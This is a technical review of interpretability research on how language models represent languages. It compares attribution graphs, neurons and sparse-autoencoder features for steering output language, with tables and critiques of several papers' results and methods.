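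Another of the paper's results can't be right as described. The paper counts a feature as specific to a language if at least half of the sequences that activate it are in that language, then reports that 77 to 89 percent of such features are typically shared between two languages. Each sequence is in only one language, so a feature can be specific to both French and German only if its sequences are exactly half French and half German, which would be true of almost no feature. The percentages must come from a different definition, and they aren't evidence that language-specific features are widely shared.

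### An Arabic failure that isn't about language identity

The graphs are also useful when a model answers incorrectly. Harrasse and colleagues asked for the opposite of "men" in all five languages. In the model trained on 90 percent English, the Arabic graph had no group of features for men and women as a pair, and the model tended to copy "men" instead of answering "women". The group appeared when English made up only 50 percent of the training text. Adding the missing features by hand to the Arabic run produced the right answer.

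In a second task, the model had to complete sentences such as "Football, cycling, baseball are all". It failed in Arabic even when the training data had equal amounts of text in each language. The features for sports were present but too weak, and strengthening them corrected the answer. The researchers attribute the weakness to the tokenizer, which breaks Arabic words into fragments that the first layers have to reassemble. Across languages, the links from the tokens to the features needed for the answer tended to be weaker where the tokenizer fragmented words more (correlation −0.82).

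In both cases, the model's problem with Arabic lay in features for meaning, which a search for language-specific units would miss. Amplifying an "Arabic" feature would have made an Arabic word more likely, but not necessarily the correct one. This may help explain why editing language-specific neurons often changes the output language without improving the model's performance in that language.

### Circuits made of neurons

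The graphs for Claude and the small models use transcoder features throughout. Anthropic did only a limited test of whether neurons would have worked as well. According to Arora and colleagues, *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper that describes the method, compared features with neurons selected by how strongly they activate, but didn't run the same tracing procedure on neurons. Selecting by activation can include very active neurons that have no effect on the answer and miss weakly active ones whose output points in exactly the right direction.

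Arora and colleagues traced neurons by their effect. To judge a circuit, they set every unit outside it to its average value and checked how much of the model's behaviour remained. With $m$ as the model's preference for the correct verb form over the incorrect one,

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit alone}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{nothing})},$$

where "nothing" means that all units are at their averages. If the full model prefers the correct form by 4, the circuit alone by 3.6 and the averaged model by 0, faithfulness is 0.9. They also ran the reverse test, averaging the circuit and keeping everything else, which should leave a value near zero. About 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B came close to ideal on both tests for English subject-verb agreement.

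They then repeated one of Anthropic's case studies with neurons. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. The procedure selected 257 neurons in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, and the researchers picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found among Claude's features. Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way. On most of 50 similar questions, reducing the activation of a single neuron in layer 23 made the model name the state instead of its capital.

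These experiments used English prompts, so they don't test how neurons represent a choice of language. However, automatic descriptions of what activates each neuron label some as English-specific and others as multilingual. For the word "capital", the circuit contains an English-specific neuron in layer 3 and a multilingual one in layer 4, and for "state" it contains an English-specific neuron in layer 0 and a multilingual one in layer 2. This resembles the path from language-specific to shared features in the transcoder graphs, but English prompts can't show whether the "multilingual" neurons would have the same role in French.

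The late language features that Harrasse and colleagues found could each match a single neuron. In the public transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski examined, the late-layer features that matched single neurons were also unusually active. A late feature that is active on most French tokens fits this description. The question would be easy to settle by comparing the features' input and output directions with those of the models' own neurons, because the small models and their transcoders are public.

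Neurons are part of the model itself, so a neuron graph needs no error nodes, which is a clear advantage. However, Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and their 23 neurons were the fraction that had helpful descriptions. Neither kind of graph can trace effects on attention patterns, because both methods hold those patterns fixed. In the "small" example, the antonym features seem to act mainly through such effects.

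### How far the graphs describe the model

An attribution graph describes the transcoder's computation, which may differ from the model's. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are successes. Error nodes can be large, and their contents are unknown. If they contain part of a language signal, the graph will understate how much the model depends on language.

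Cross-layer transcoders can also misrepresent the path that language information takes through a model. Training rewards them for using few features, so they may use one feature that writes directly from layer 3 to layer 20 instead of a chain of features that renew the signal along the way. A graph could therefore show an early French detector acting directly on the final word when the model actually passes the information through several intermediate steps. Removing or swapping the detector would change the answer in either case, so a successful intervention wouldn't reveal the difference.

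Some of the agreement between graphs and interventions is also automatic. Anthropic's procedure holds the activations up to a chosen layer at their edited values, so direct effects within those layers have to match the graph. The change in the model's answer is much better evidence, as Lindsey and colleagues say, and that change was clear for the three swaps. Lamsiyah and colleagues ask for more evidence before accepting a circuit, including tests of each proposed link and of other routes the signal could take.

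Researchers outside Anthropic can't run those tests on Claude 3.5 Haiku, because neither its weights nor its transcoder is public. They can run them on the models that Harrasse and colleagues released, and with Llama 3.1 8B they could directly compare neurons and features on the "small" prompts.

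## Steering the output language with sparse features

When Anthropic's researchers swapped a group of language features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the language of a one-word answer changed. Steering has a harder goal, because the model has to write whole sentences in the new language and they have to make sense. The usual method adds a multiple of one feature's direction to the residual stream at one layer, at every token:

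$$h' = h + \alpha\, d_j.$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the steering. If it is too small, the model continues an English prompt in English. If it is too large, the text becomes incoherent, partly because each later block rescales its input to a standard length. Suppose the residual stream has length 100 and $d_j$ has length 1 and is perpendicular to it. The original content, which includes the topic of the text and how the current sentence began, keeps $100/141 = 71$ percent of its size after rescaling when $\alpha = 100$, but only 32 percent when $\alpha = 300$.

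### Strength and coherence

To test steering without a prompt, Andrylie and colleagues ran Llama 3.2 1B from the beginning-of-text token 100 times per language, amplifying all of that language's features in every layer. A language model then judged whether the text had changed language and whether it was coherent. Higher values of $\alpha$ produced the target language more often, but also more incoherent and partly coherent text.

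In one example, with the German features at $\alpha = 0.4$, the model wrote Python code with the usual English keywords and a printed message in German. The message is understandable but begins with a grammatical mistake, "In der Badezimmer" instead of "Im Badezimmer". In another example, with the Chinese features at $\alpha = 0.3$, the model's text ended by repeating a phrase about Python 3.5.

Steering with a single feature seems to tolerate more error in the steering strength $\alpha$. In *Evaluating the Impact of SAE-based Language Steering on LLM Performance*, Zwirner, Hu and colleagues (2026) set $\alpha$ to the difference between the feature's typical activation on the target language and on five others. Halving this value sharply reduced how often the model wrote in the target language and lowered translation quality. Raising it by 50% increased the success rate and slightly improved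 the translations. They expect that raising it further would eventually do harm, but they didn't test this.

### One feature in Gemma 2

Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025) report the best-known result in *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering*. They ran 1,000 English sentences and their translations through Gemma 2 2B and 9B and looked for the features whose activation differed most between English and the other language. They tested the top three features in each layer, one at a time, by adding the measured difference to the feature's activation while the model continued an English prompt.

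They used 500 open-ended prompts, such as "Artificial intelligence is important because". A language classifier checked the output language. To measure preserved meaning, they used LaBSE, a model that turns sentences in different languages into comparable vectors, and computed the cosine similarity between the prompt and the output. Outputs in the wrong language scored zero. For comparison, they asked the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B to "Please generate in" the target language. These are the results for the 9B model:

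| | Chinese | Japanese | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right language, steering | 97.8% | 93.8% | 88.8% | 85.2% |
| Right language, prompting | 35.6% | 59.8% | 78.6% | 62.6% |
| Similarity, steering | 0.509 | 0.435 | 0.458 | 0.395 |
| Similarity, prompting | 0.277 | 0.444 | 0.595 | 0.477 |

The paper's abstract reports a success rate of "up to 90%", which is lower than the paper's figures for Chinese and Japanese. Each layer's figure is for the best of three features, apparently chosen on the same prompts used to measure success. This selection inflates the figures, but the effect should be small with 500 prompts.

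The similarity scores are harder to interpret because they reflect both how often the output was in the right language and how similar it was to the prompt. Dividing each score by the success rate gives the average similarity among outputs in the right language, which is between 0.46 and 0.52 for steering and between 0.74 and 0.78 for prompting, assuming that wrong-language outputs also scored zero for prompting. Prompting failed more often, but its successful outputs stayed much closer to the prompt. Some of them may have been translations of the prompt, which would score very high without continuing it.

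As evidence that steering preserves meaning, Chou and colleagues also note that two unsteered English outputs from the same prompt have a similarity of only 0.456. The steering scores, however, compare an output with its prompt rather than with another output.

Most of the printed French and Spanish examples are fluent and on topic. Three of the Chinese and Japanese ones have clear problems, though a classifier could still count them as successes. The Chinese continuation of "Inflation affects the society by" starts with inflation, moves to ventilation ducts, whose Chinese name begins with the same character, and ends with a coup. Another Chinese output turns a sentence about replicating experiments into a multiple-choice question about wind farms. A Japanese output repeatedly uses the English words "It" and "They" as subjects.

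Steering worked best in the later layers (about 29 to 36 of 42 for Spanish and French) and had little effect in early ones. At layer 29, one attention head contributed far more than any other to the language features of all four languages, but mainly when the text was in the feature's own language. Chou and colleagues acknowledge that this is a correlation, and they didn't test whether steering or language choice depends on that head.

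### Using features to decide where to steer

In the method of Deng and colleagues, the features don't supply the direction at all. The direction is a mean-difference vector $v$, the average activation on the target language minus the average on the source language. The features determine at which tokens to add it:

$$x' = \begin{cases} x + v & \text{if the top two source-language features are active on } x, \\ x & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

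Suppose the model has to continue a French text in Japanese. The French features are active on the French text, so the gated vector pushes the model toward Japanese there. Once the model is writing Japanese, the French features should be off and the vector is no longer applied, whereas an ungated vector would keep pushing at every token.

The researchers measured the success rate, which is how often the continuation was in the target language, and the model's loss on unrelated text in other languages. They compared a gated vector in three consecutive layers with an ungated one in a single layer. The gated version had a higher success rate in 21 of 27 combinations of model and language, and a lower loss in 25. In Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate for Spanish rose from 85.7 to 97.0 percent, and the loss on other languages fell from 3.7 to 3.0. For Thai, the success rate fell from 88.4 to 78.0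 percent.

The lower loss follows largely from the method, because the gate rarely opens on text in other languages. The success rates are more informative, but the two versions differ in the number of layers as well as the gate. Deng and colleagues used a single layer for the ungated vector because adding it in several layers worked less well in another of their tasks. The experiment is good evidence that the features detect a language reliably, but it doesn't test whether their directions are good for steering.

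### Translation without naming the language

Wong and colleagues tested steering on translation, where success and quality are both easy to score. They reused Kojima and colleagues' prompt, which asks for a translation into an unnamed "target language", so only the steering determines the output language.

Their steering vector combines the language-specific features that LangFIR finds by filtering with random tokens. Each feature's direction is weighted by its average activation on the target language:

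$$v = \sum_{j \in S} \bar f_j\, d_j.$$

The steering vector $v$ is scaled to length 1, multiplied by $\alpha$ and added at one layer. A vector built from ten sentences in the target language works about as well as one built from a larger sample, and even a single feature does well. Without the random-token filter, the vector consists mostly of features unrelated to language, and accuracy falls about 18-fold.

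They scored translations with BLEU, which measures how many of the output's words and short word sequences also appear in a reference translation. It runs from 0 to 100, with a penalty for outputs that are too short. A good translation in different words can still get a low score. They computed BLEU only on outputs in the right language, then multiplied it by the share of outputs that were. A method that succeeds 80 percent of the time with a BLEU of 25 therefore scores 20. These are averages over 12 languages and three collections of sentences:

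| Method | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.8 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| LangFIR | 15.5 | 26.6 | 23.4 | 21.8 |
| DiffMean | 15.3 | 23.9 | 22.2 | 20.5 |
| DiffMean computed on SAE features | 14.7 | 23.2 | 4.7 | 14.2 |
| Gated DiffMean | 9.0 | 10.8 | 22.6 | 14.1 |
| Naming the language in the prompt | 22.2 | 35.5 | 34.7 | 30.8 |

DiffMean, the plain mean-difference vector, needs no autoencoder. LangFIR beats it by only 1.3 points on average, and most of that gain comes from Gemma 3 4B. LangFIR's clearer advantage is that it needs only target-language text, while DiffMean used parallel sentences in this comparison. For someone who already has a few hundred translated sentences, these results give little reason to train or download an autoencoder.

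Gated DiffMean did much worse on the Gemma models than on Llama. This may be because the source language here is English, so the gate depends on the few, weak English features in these dictionaries.

Naming the language in the prompt worked far better than any steering method. Wong and colleagues treat prompting as a reference point rather than a competing method because it depends on the model following instructions. That is reasonable for studying the model's internals, but prompting is the better choice for anyone who just wants a translation.

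### When prompting does worse

The ranking of the methods changes when a long English passage comes first. Wong and colleagues gave the models an English passage and an English question from XQuAD, and wanted the answer in Spanish, German, Vietnamese, Turkish or Chinese. They scored answers by F1, which here measures word overlap with the reference answer. LangFIR averaged 19.4, DiffMean 18.9 and prompting 10.8. The prompted models nearly always answered in English.

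Without steering or an instruction, the models averaged 13.2, which is higher than their average with prompting. Steering added only about 6 points to this baseline. Many answers in such datasets are names or numbers, which can be the same in English and the target language. That probably explains why the unsteered score isn't close to zero.

Zwirner and colleagues found a similar reversal and also combined the two methods. In their translation test, Llama 3.1 8B wrote German 100 percent of the time when prompted and 97 percent when steered, but BLEU fell from 37.6 to 18.3 with steering. They attribute the drop to extra text that BLEU counts as errors, since the steered model often continues after the translation with repeated digits or another English sentence.

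The steered translations themselves also contain errors. One German sample begins "Auf Montag, Wissenschaftler", which copies English word order and uses the wrong preposition. A Chinese sample garbles the part about an airport closing. Run-on text therefore explains some of the drop in BLEU, but probably not all of it.

For question answering they used MLQA, with 100 English passages and questions for each of three languages, and had GPT-4 judge whether the answers were correct:

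| Llama 3.1 8B | German | Spanish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the target language, prompting | 36% | 29% | 20% |
| In the target language, steering | 38% | 80% | 82% |
| In the target language, both | 84% | 95% | 96% |
| Correct and in the target language, prompting | 27% | 18% | 13% |
| Correct and in the target language, steering | 27% | 44% | 46% |
| Correct and in the target language, both | 60% | 64% | 55% |

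Combining the two methods gave the most useful result here. For German, neither worked well alone, but together they more than doubled the number of correct answers. Among answers in the right language, accuracy was roughly similar for each method alone and for the combination, between 55 and 75 percent. The samples are too small to show whether steering makes the answers slightly worse.

Zwirner and colleagues think prompting failed because the task is hard for a small model. A simpler reason may be that they used the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which had not been trained to follow instructions. An instruction-tuned model might well need no steering on this task. Chou and colleagues also had low success rates when they prompted an instruction-tuned model, but their prompts were unfinished English sentences with a very short instruction in front.

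Steered answers also continue after answering the question. *Improving SAE-based Language Steering with Prompting in Large Language Models*, a shorter paper by Zwirner, Hu and colleagues on the same experiments, includes a correct Chinese answer after which the model generates a new question and then an instruction, written in Chinese, not to use Chinese.

### Dictionaries trained on many languages

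Most public dictionaries were trained on largely English text, so training one on many languages might give better features for steering. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) tests this with two sets of autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. One set was trained on English Wikipedia and the other on equal amounts of Wikipedia text from each of 21 languages, with everything else the same. The paper reports that each training set has 2.1 billion tokens, but its settings (30,000 steps of 4,096 tokens) amount to only about 123 million tokens per autoencoder.

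Each model had to translate an English sentence. The prompt was in one language, such as German, and the steering pushed the output toward another, such as Arabic. The table gives results for a well-performing layer in each model. The quality measure, spBLEU, is a form of BLEU that also works for languages without spaces between words.

| Dictionary | Llama, right language | Llama, spBLEU | Gemma, right language | Gemma, spBLEU |
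|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 languages | 57.0% | 22.5 | 54.4% | 24.8 |
| English only | 60.9% | 21.0 | 52.2% | 24.9 |
| Llama Scope or Gemma Scope | 0.1% | 0.0 | 45.0% | 15.7 |

In Llama, the English-only dictionaries produced the right language more often in four of the five layers tested, while the multilingual ones gave somewhat better translations in all but the deepest. In Gemma, the differences at this layer are tiny. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that multilingual dictionaries consistently do better on both language accuracy and quality.

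The steering method may explain why the training text mattered so little. It takes the average feature activations on the target language, $\bar f_+$, subtracts the average on all the other languages, $\bar f_-$, and passes the difference through the decoder. Because the decoder is linear, this gives

$$W_{\text{dec}}(\bar f_+ - \bar f_-) = \bar{\hat x}_+ - \bar{\hat x}_-,$$

where $\bar{\hat x}$ is the average reconstructed activation. The result is the ordinary mean-difference vector, computed on reconstructions. If the dictionary reconstructs activations well, it makes no difference whether any single feature stands for a language. A test that steers with one or two selected features would say much more about whether multilingual training produces cleaner ones.

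The same formula helps explain Llama Scope's failure. Wong and colleagues also got poor results when they computed DiffMean on all of its features, scoring 4.7 in Llama 3.1 8B. Yet a few selected features from the same set of dictionaries scored 23.4, and Zwirner and colleagues reliably switched the language with one. So Llama Scope contains good language directions, but other differences seem to outweigh them in the full sum. *Multilingual Steering by Design* attributes the failure partly to English-heavy training text, but that can't be the main cause, because the paper's own English-only dictionaries worked.

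*Strengthening Target-Language Features* (August 2026) describes a training-free method that steers with several features but not all of them. The method ranks features by the absolute difference in their average activation between the target language and a reference text. It keeps the top $k$ differences, sets the rest to zero, and decodes the result into a steering vector. The differences keep their signs, so the vector also steers away from features that are more active on the reference text.

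*Multilingual Steering by Design* also proposes a way to choose the layer before steering. At each layer $\ell$, it computes a mean-difference vector for each language and measures the share $f_\ell$ of the variation in the correlations between these vectors that a single common component explains. It calls $f_\ell$ multilinguality and $1 - f_\ell$ separability, and selects layers where the two balance, which is where $f_\ell$ crosses one half. For Gemma 2 9B, the rule selects layers 14 and 23.

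With the multilingual dictionary, steering at the two selected layers produced the right language 54 percent of the time at layer 14 but only 24 percent at layer 23. At layer 32 it was 17 percent, although Chou and colleagues had their best results in the same model at around that depth. Steering strength may explain the difference. *Multilingual Steering by Design* uses the same $\alpha$ in every layer, and the residual stream usually grows with depth, so a fixed multiplier may be too weak in late layers. Chou and colleagues measured the size of their edit separately for each layer.

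Gemma Scope's results at different layers also show the trade-off between switching languages and output quality. Steering at layer 6 produced the right language 74 percent of the time, with an spBLEU of 8.0. Steering at layer 14 produced it only 45 percent of the time, but the spBLEU was nearly twice as high.

### Preventing unwanted switches

Language features can also keep a model in the language it is already using. Multilingual models sometimes insert a Chinese word into an English or Thai answer. In one *Qwen-Scope* example, the researchers ranked the features active on such an answer and suppressed a strongly active Chinese one. The model then answered fully in English. In another example, they activated a classical Chinese feature, and the model continued a modern Chinese story in a classical style.

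Deng, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *SASFT*, build this into fine-tuning, so that nobody has to edit activations while the model is running. They found that the input to the Chinese feature, before the autoencoder sets weak values to zero, rises just before a model slips into Chinese. Their method adds a penalty whenever this value exceeds its usual level on text in other languages:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reduce}} = \sum_{s} \text{ReLU}\big(f_s(x) - a_s\big),$$

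where $a_s$ is that usual level for feature $s$. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the penalty cut unwanted switches to Chinese, Russian or Korean by more than half in 23 of 30 cases. The switches were already rare. In the worst case, Gemma 2 2B slipped into Korean in 3.45 percent of answers, and the penalty reduced this to 0.73 percent. Directly penalising tokens of the unwanted language usually helped less. Scores on general benchmarks mostly changed by no more than two or three points in either direction.

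The researchers detected unwanted language switches by script because existing tools often miss a single foreign word. The method would therefore help just as much if its "Chinese" feature responded only to Chinese characters. Switches between languages that share an alphabet, such as Spanish and Portuguese, would be a harder test.

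## Neurons and features in the same steering test

Most of the steering experiments so far compared sparse features with prompts or mean-difference vectors. *CLaS-Bench*, a benchmark from January 2026, tests neurons and a sparse-autoencoder method on the same questions in the same model, and the neurons did far better. This result is solid for the two methods as tested, but it is weaker evidence about neurons and features in general because the methods also differ in many other ways.

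### The questions and the score

The benchmark has 70 open-ended questions, such as one asking for the basics of quantum computing and one asking the model to introduce itself as a medieval knight at a royal banquet. The researchers machine-translated the questions from English into 31 other languages, and native speakers corrected the translations. For each target language, the model gets every question in all 32 languages and must answer in the target language, giving 70 × 32 = 2,240 answers. The main results are for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the instruction-tuned version of the model.

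The fastText classifier identifies the language of each answer, and $F$ is the percentage of answers in the target language. A second language model, Qwen3 8B, rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for relevance and coherence, and $R$ is the average rating as a percentage of the maximum. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$S = \frac{2FR}{F+R}.$$

When the SAE method steers toward Chinese, for example, $F$ is 83.5 and $R$ is 87.4, so

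$$S = \frac{2 \times 83.5 \times 87.4}{83.5 + 87.4} \approx 85.4.$$

For Vietnamese, the same method has an $F$ of 6.0 and an $R$ of 85.5. Their harmonic mean is about 11, while their ordinary average would be about 46, so a method can't score well by leaving the model unchanged.

The judge has instructions to ignore the language of an answer, so a good English answer counts as fully relevant even if the target is Vietnamese. Of the 2,240 questions, 70 are already in the target language, so a model that always answered in the language of the question would have an $F$ of 3.1 without any steering.

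### Neurons ahead in all 32 languages

These are the averages for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct:

| Method | In the target language | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffMean | 83.5 | 85.5 | 84.5 |
| LAPE neurons | 80.2 | 80.0 | 80.1 |
| Prompt in English | 54.8 | 88.5 | 67.7 |
| Prompt in the target language | 53.5 | 90.4 | 67.3 |
| Direction from a linear classifier | 34.0 | 85.2 | 48.6 |
| Mean difference of SAE features | 29.5 | 74.3 | 42.3 |
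| Linear discriminant analysis | 13.9 | 79.3 | 23.6 |
| Principal components | 48.6 | 8.9 | 15.1 |

LAPE neurons, which fire mostly on one or a few languages, beat the SAE method in every language. They came close to DiffMean and beat it in eight languages, including German, Hindi and Persian.

The scores in the last column are harmonic means of the two averages beside them. Averaging the 32 individual scores instead gives 81.9 for DiffMean, 77.9 for neurons, 63.7 for the English prompt and 37.6 for the SAE method. These four stay in the same order, and the gap between neurons and the SAE method grows from 38 points to 40.

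The low scores for prompting seem to be specific to this model and set-up. When a question in any of the languages ended with "Respond in English", Llama answered in English only 3.7 percent of the time, barely more than if it had ignored the instruction. The same instruction worked 89.1 percent of the time in Aya Expanse 8B, a multilingual model. Prompting in English had the best average score there, 90.2, compared with 84.2 for neurons and 83.1 for DiffMean. The researchers couldn't test the SAE method on Aya because no public autoencoders were available for it.

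The linear classifiers show that detecting a language is much easier than controlling it. From layer 14 onward, they identified a text's language with more than 99 percent accuracy, but steering along their directions scored only 48.6. With the principal-component method, the language classifier labelled 85.5 percent of the Danish outputs as Danish, but nearly all of them were useless, with a relevance score of only 9.7.

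### Switching the language and answering the question

The averages hide large differences between languages:

| Target | Neurons: in target | Neurons: relevance | Neurons: score | SAE: in target | SAE: relevance | SAE: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 97.4 | 95.1 | 96.2 | 83.5 | 87.4 | 85.4 |
| Ukrainian | 98.7 | 85.4 | 91.6 | 76.4 | 64.1 | 69.7 |
| Arabic | 92.9 | 66.0 | 77.2 | 51.1 | 47.9 | 49.5 |
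| Vietnamese | 96.2 | 93.8 | 95.0 | 6.0 | 85.5 | 11.3 |
| Japanese | 92.4 | 76.1 | 83.5 | 5.3 | 83.1 | 10.0 |
| Danish | 38.2 | 90.1 | 53.7 | 20.9 | 75.8 | 32.7 |
| Kazakh | 71.4 | 17.9 | 28.7 | 4.7 | 69.0 | 8.8 |
| Tibetan | 4.2 | 43.1 | 7.6 | 3.2 | 85.4 | 6.1 |

For Vietnamese and Japanese, the SAE method mostly failed to change the language, and its high relevance scores come almost entirely from sensible answers in the wrong language. For Arabic, about half the answers were in the right language, but relevance fell to 47.9, so the edit also damaged the text.

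$F$ and $R$ give only upper and lower bounds on the share of answers that were both relevant and in the target language. Wrong-language answers make up $100 - F$ percent of the total, so excluding them lowers $R$ by at most that many points. The share is therefore between $F + R - 100$ and the smaller of $F$ and $R$. Averaged over all languages, it is at least $80.2 + 80.0 - 100 = 60.2$ percent for neurons and at most 29.5 percent for the SAE method, so neurons did at least twice as well on this stricter measure.

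The neurons were weakest at separating closely related languages. Steering with them produced Swedish 86.3 percent of the time, but Norwegian only 56.9 percent and Danish only 38.2 percent. It produced Czech 89.3 percent of the time, but Slovak only 57.8 percent. Gurgurov and colleagues found that Danish and Swedish share about two thirds of their LAPE neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, so activating the Danish neurons also activates many Swedish ones. DiffMean produced Danish 92.8 percent of the time, which shows that the model has a usable Danish direction. A good Danish feature could provide one too, but the SAE method did worse than the neurons here too.

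Steering failed differently for Tibetan. Neurons, DiffMean and the SAE method each produced Tibetan in less than 5 percent of answers. An explicit English instruction produced it 64.6 percent of the time, but with a relevance of only 22.6. The model probably can't write much useful Tibetan, and steering can't add an ability it doesn't have. The neurons usually did make the model write Kazakh, but the answers were mostly poor.

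The researchers suggest that the SAE method works well for languages with a lot of available text, such as German, Spanish and Hindi, and that the dictionaries' training text may not have covered every language well. The results don't fit the first suggestion neatly, because Japanese has the highest resource rating in their language list but scored 10.0, while Ukrainian is rated two levels lower and scored 69.7. Poor coverage in the training text could still explain the Japanese result, since a language can be common on the web but rare in one training set.

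### What the SAE method adds to the model

For each pair of languages, the researchers averaged the feature activations on 10 million tokens of each language and took the difference, scaled to length 1. During generation they encoded the residual stream $h$ as features $f$, added a multiple of this scaled difference $\hat\Delta$, decoded the result, and added back the part of $h$ that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Leaving out the bias terms, that part is $\varepsilon = h - W_{\text{dec}} f$, so the edit simplifies:

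$$h' = W_{\text{dec}}(f + \alpha\hat\Delta) + \varepsilon = h + \alpha\,W_{\text{dec}}\hat\Delta.$$

The method adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, as DiffMean does. The vector combines every feature whose average differs between the two languages, including any that differ because of topic or style. The researchers didn't select features that identify a language, so their result provides little evidence of how well one such feature can steer.

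They suggest that the low score may come from reconstruction error. Lamsiyah and colleagues re-examine this result in their October 2026 survey and reject the simplest version of that explanation, because the method adds the error back. The formula above also shows this, since the edit disappears when $\alpha$ is zero.

Reconstruction error could still matter indirectly, because the steering vector includes only the part of the language difference that the dictionary can reconstruct. If the dictionary represents Vietnamese badly, much of the difference between Vietnamese and English falls into the error and is left out of the vector. Comparing the SAE vector with the DiffMean vector at the same layer would test this. A high cosine similarity for Chinese and a low one for Vietnamese would suggest that the dictionary represents Vietnamese less well.

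### Layers and strengths

The researchers had dictionaries for only five of the model's 32 layers (4, 12, 18, 20 and 25). They could try DiffMean at any layer, which gave it more chances to find a good setting. But DiffMean did best at layer 20, which had a dictionary, so the missing layers alone probably don't explain why the SAE method did so much worse. The SAE method's own best layer might still have been one without a dictionary.

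The steering strength is a bigger uncertainty. The researchers say in the main text that the SAE method worked best at layer 25 with a strength of 15, but their appendix lists a strength of 5 for that layer. Lamsiyah and colleagues use the appendix figure and describe the discrepancy as unresolved. If the reported scores come from a strength of 5, the researchers ran the method at a third of the strength they call best. They also found that later layers generally need stronger edits.

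The edit may have been too weak for Vietnamese, Japanese and Indonesian, where the language rarely changed and relevance stayed above 80. That explanation fits Arabic and Greek less well. The model wrote Greek in only 29.4 percent of answers, but relevance had already dropped to 57.7, so a stronger edit would probably have lowered it further. Using the same strength for all 32 languages may be a poor choice for this method.

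Using a strength of 5 for both DiffMean and the SAE method is also not a matched comparison. The DiffMean vector has length 1 in the residual stream before it is multiplied by $\alpha$, while the SAE difference has length 1 in the space of feature activations, so its length can change when it is decoded. Suppose the difference consists of two features with equal weights of 0.71, each with a direction of length 1. If the directions are perpendicular, the decoded vector has length 1. If their cosine similarity is 0.5, it has length 1.22, or 0.71 if the weights have opposite signs. Lamsiyah and colleagues make the general point that equal coefficients in two dictionaries need not be equal interventions.

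### How the neuron edit differs

The neuron method isn't limited to a single layer. It uses the additive or replacement edits that Gurgurov and colleagues tested earlier, and it can switch off neurons that belong to other languages. In the researchers' tuning experiments, switching those neurons off worked better than only activating the target language's neurons, and results improved slightly as the share of selected neurons rose from 1 to 5 percent. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons, so 5 percent is about 23,000 across all languages.

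This gives the neuron method two possible advantages. It can renew the language signal in many layers, while the SAE method changes only one. However, most of the selected neurons are in layers 24 to 28, close to the SAE edit. The neuron method also gives each neuron a value typical of the target language, so the size of its edit varies with the language, while the SAE edit always has the same length in feature space.

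Switching off other languages' neurons may be less of an advantage than it seems, because the SAE method does something similar when it subtracts the average features of the source language.

Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that the benchmark shows an advantage for the complete DiffMean procedure with its chosen settings, but doesn't establish that the dictionary is the reason. The comparison with neurons needs the same caution because the methods differ in even more ways. They propose pairing several dictionaries with the same feature-selection rules and editing methods, then comparing the results with direct activation vectors given equal access to labels and tuning. They would plot each method's success against the damage it does elsewhere. Adding LAPE neurons to that design would allow a much fairer test of whether features or neurons steer better.

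### Neural FOXP2's missing neuron results

Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) planned a more closely matched comparison for Neural FOXP2, their method for making Hindi or Spanish the default output language of Llama 3 8B. The units they edit are features of autoencoders trained on the residual stream, although they call them "language neurons".

The method aims at the first three tokens of an answer, on the theory that the model usually continues in whatever language it starts with. For a prompt $x$ and position $t$, the researchers add up the probabilities of all target-language tokens and subtract those of all English tokens:

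$$\Delta M(x,t) = \sum_{u \in V_{\text{target}}} p(u \mid x,t) - \sum_{u \in V_{\text{English}}} p(u \mid x,t).$$

The researchers choose features that are more active on the target language than on matched English prompts and that increase $\Delta M$ when their activations are raised. A feature's score is the product of these two measurements, so a feature that detects Hindi but doesn't promote it scores zero. They then find the main directions in which the selected features change between English and the target language. The final edit pushes along those directions and suppresses a direction for English, in a limited range of layers.

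The proposed test of LAPE neurons sensibly applies the neuron and feature edits at the same token position and in the same layers. One version gives both methods the same number of units, and another gives them the same amount of compute. The strength of the neuron edit must also stay within the same limits as the feature edit on lost task performance and leakage to other languages. CLaS-Bench has none of these controls.

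But the paper reports no results for this comparison. The caption of the main results table mentions a LAPE baseline, but neither that table nor its extended version in the appendix has a row for it. The appendix predicts that neurons may leak more into other languages or harm task performance more than features do, but it gives no measurements to support this.

The extended table has a more serious problem. Its caption describes the numbers as "illustrative placeholders", and its averages match those in the main table, so it is unclear whether the main table contains real measurements. The earlier finding that a dense version of the edit interferes more with other languages comes from the main table and shouldn't count as evidence until someone confirms it.

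### The same argument about English concepts

A year before CLaS-Bench, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) started a wider argument about steering with sparse features. The benchmark covers only English and tests how well different methods detect concepts and make a model bring them into its answers. The main result was that even simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders. Prompting generally did better than the other existing methods.

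Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?*, which they call a partial rebuttal, that this result understates how well sparse autoencoders can steer. When they used labelled examples to select and describe the features, SAE steering came close to the benchmark's reference result for LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains small additions to a model's weights. They also found that very sparse dictionaries may not be necessary for successful steering.

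Labelled examples can be hard to obtain for an abstract concept, but text in a known language is easy to collect, so better selection should be practical here. In Wong and colleagues' translation experiments, a few selected language features steered Llama 3.1 8B far better than a mean difference over the whole dictionary.

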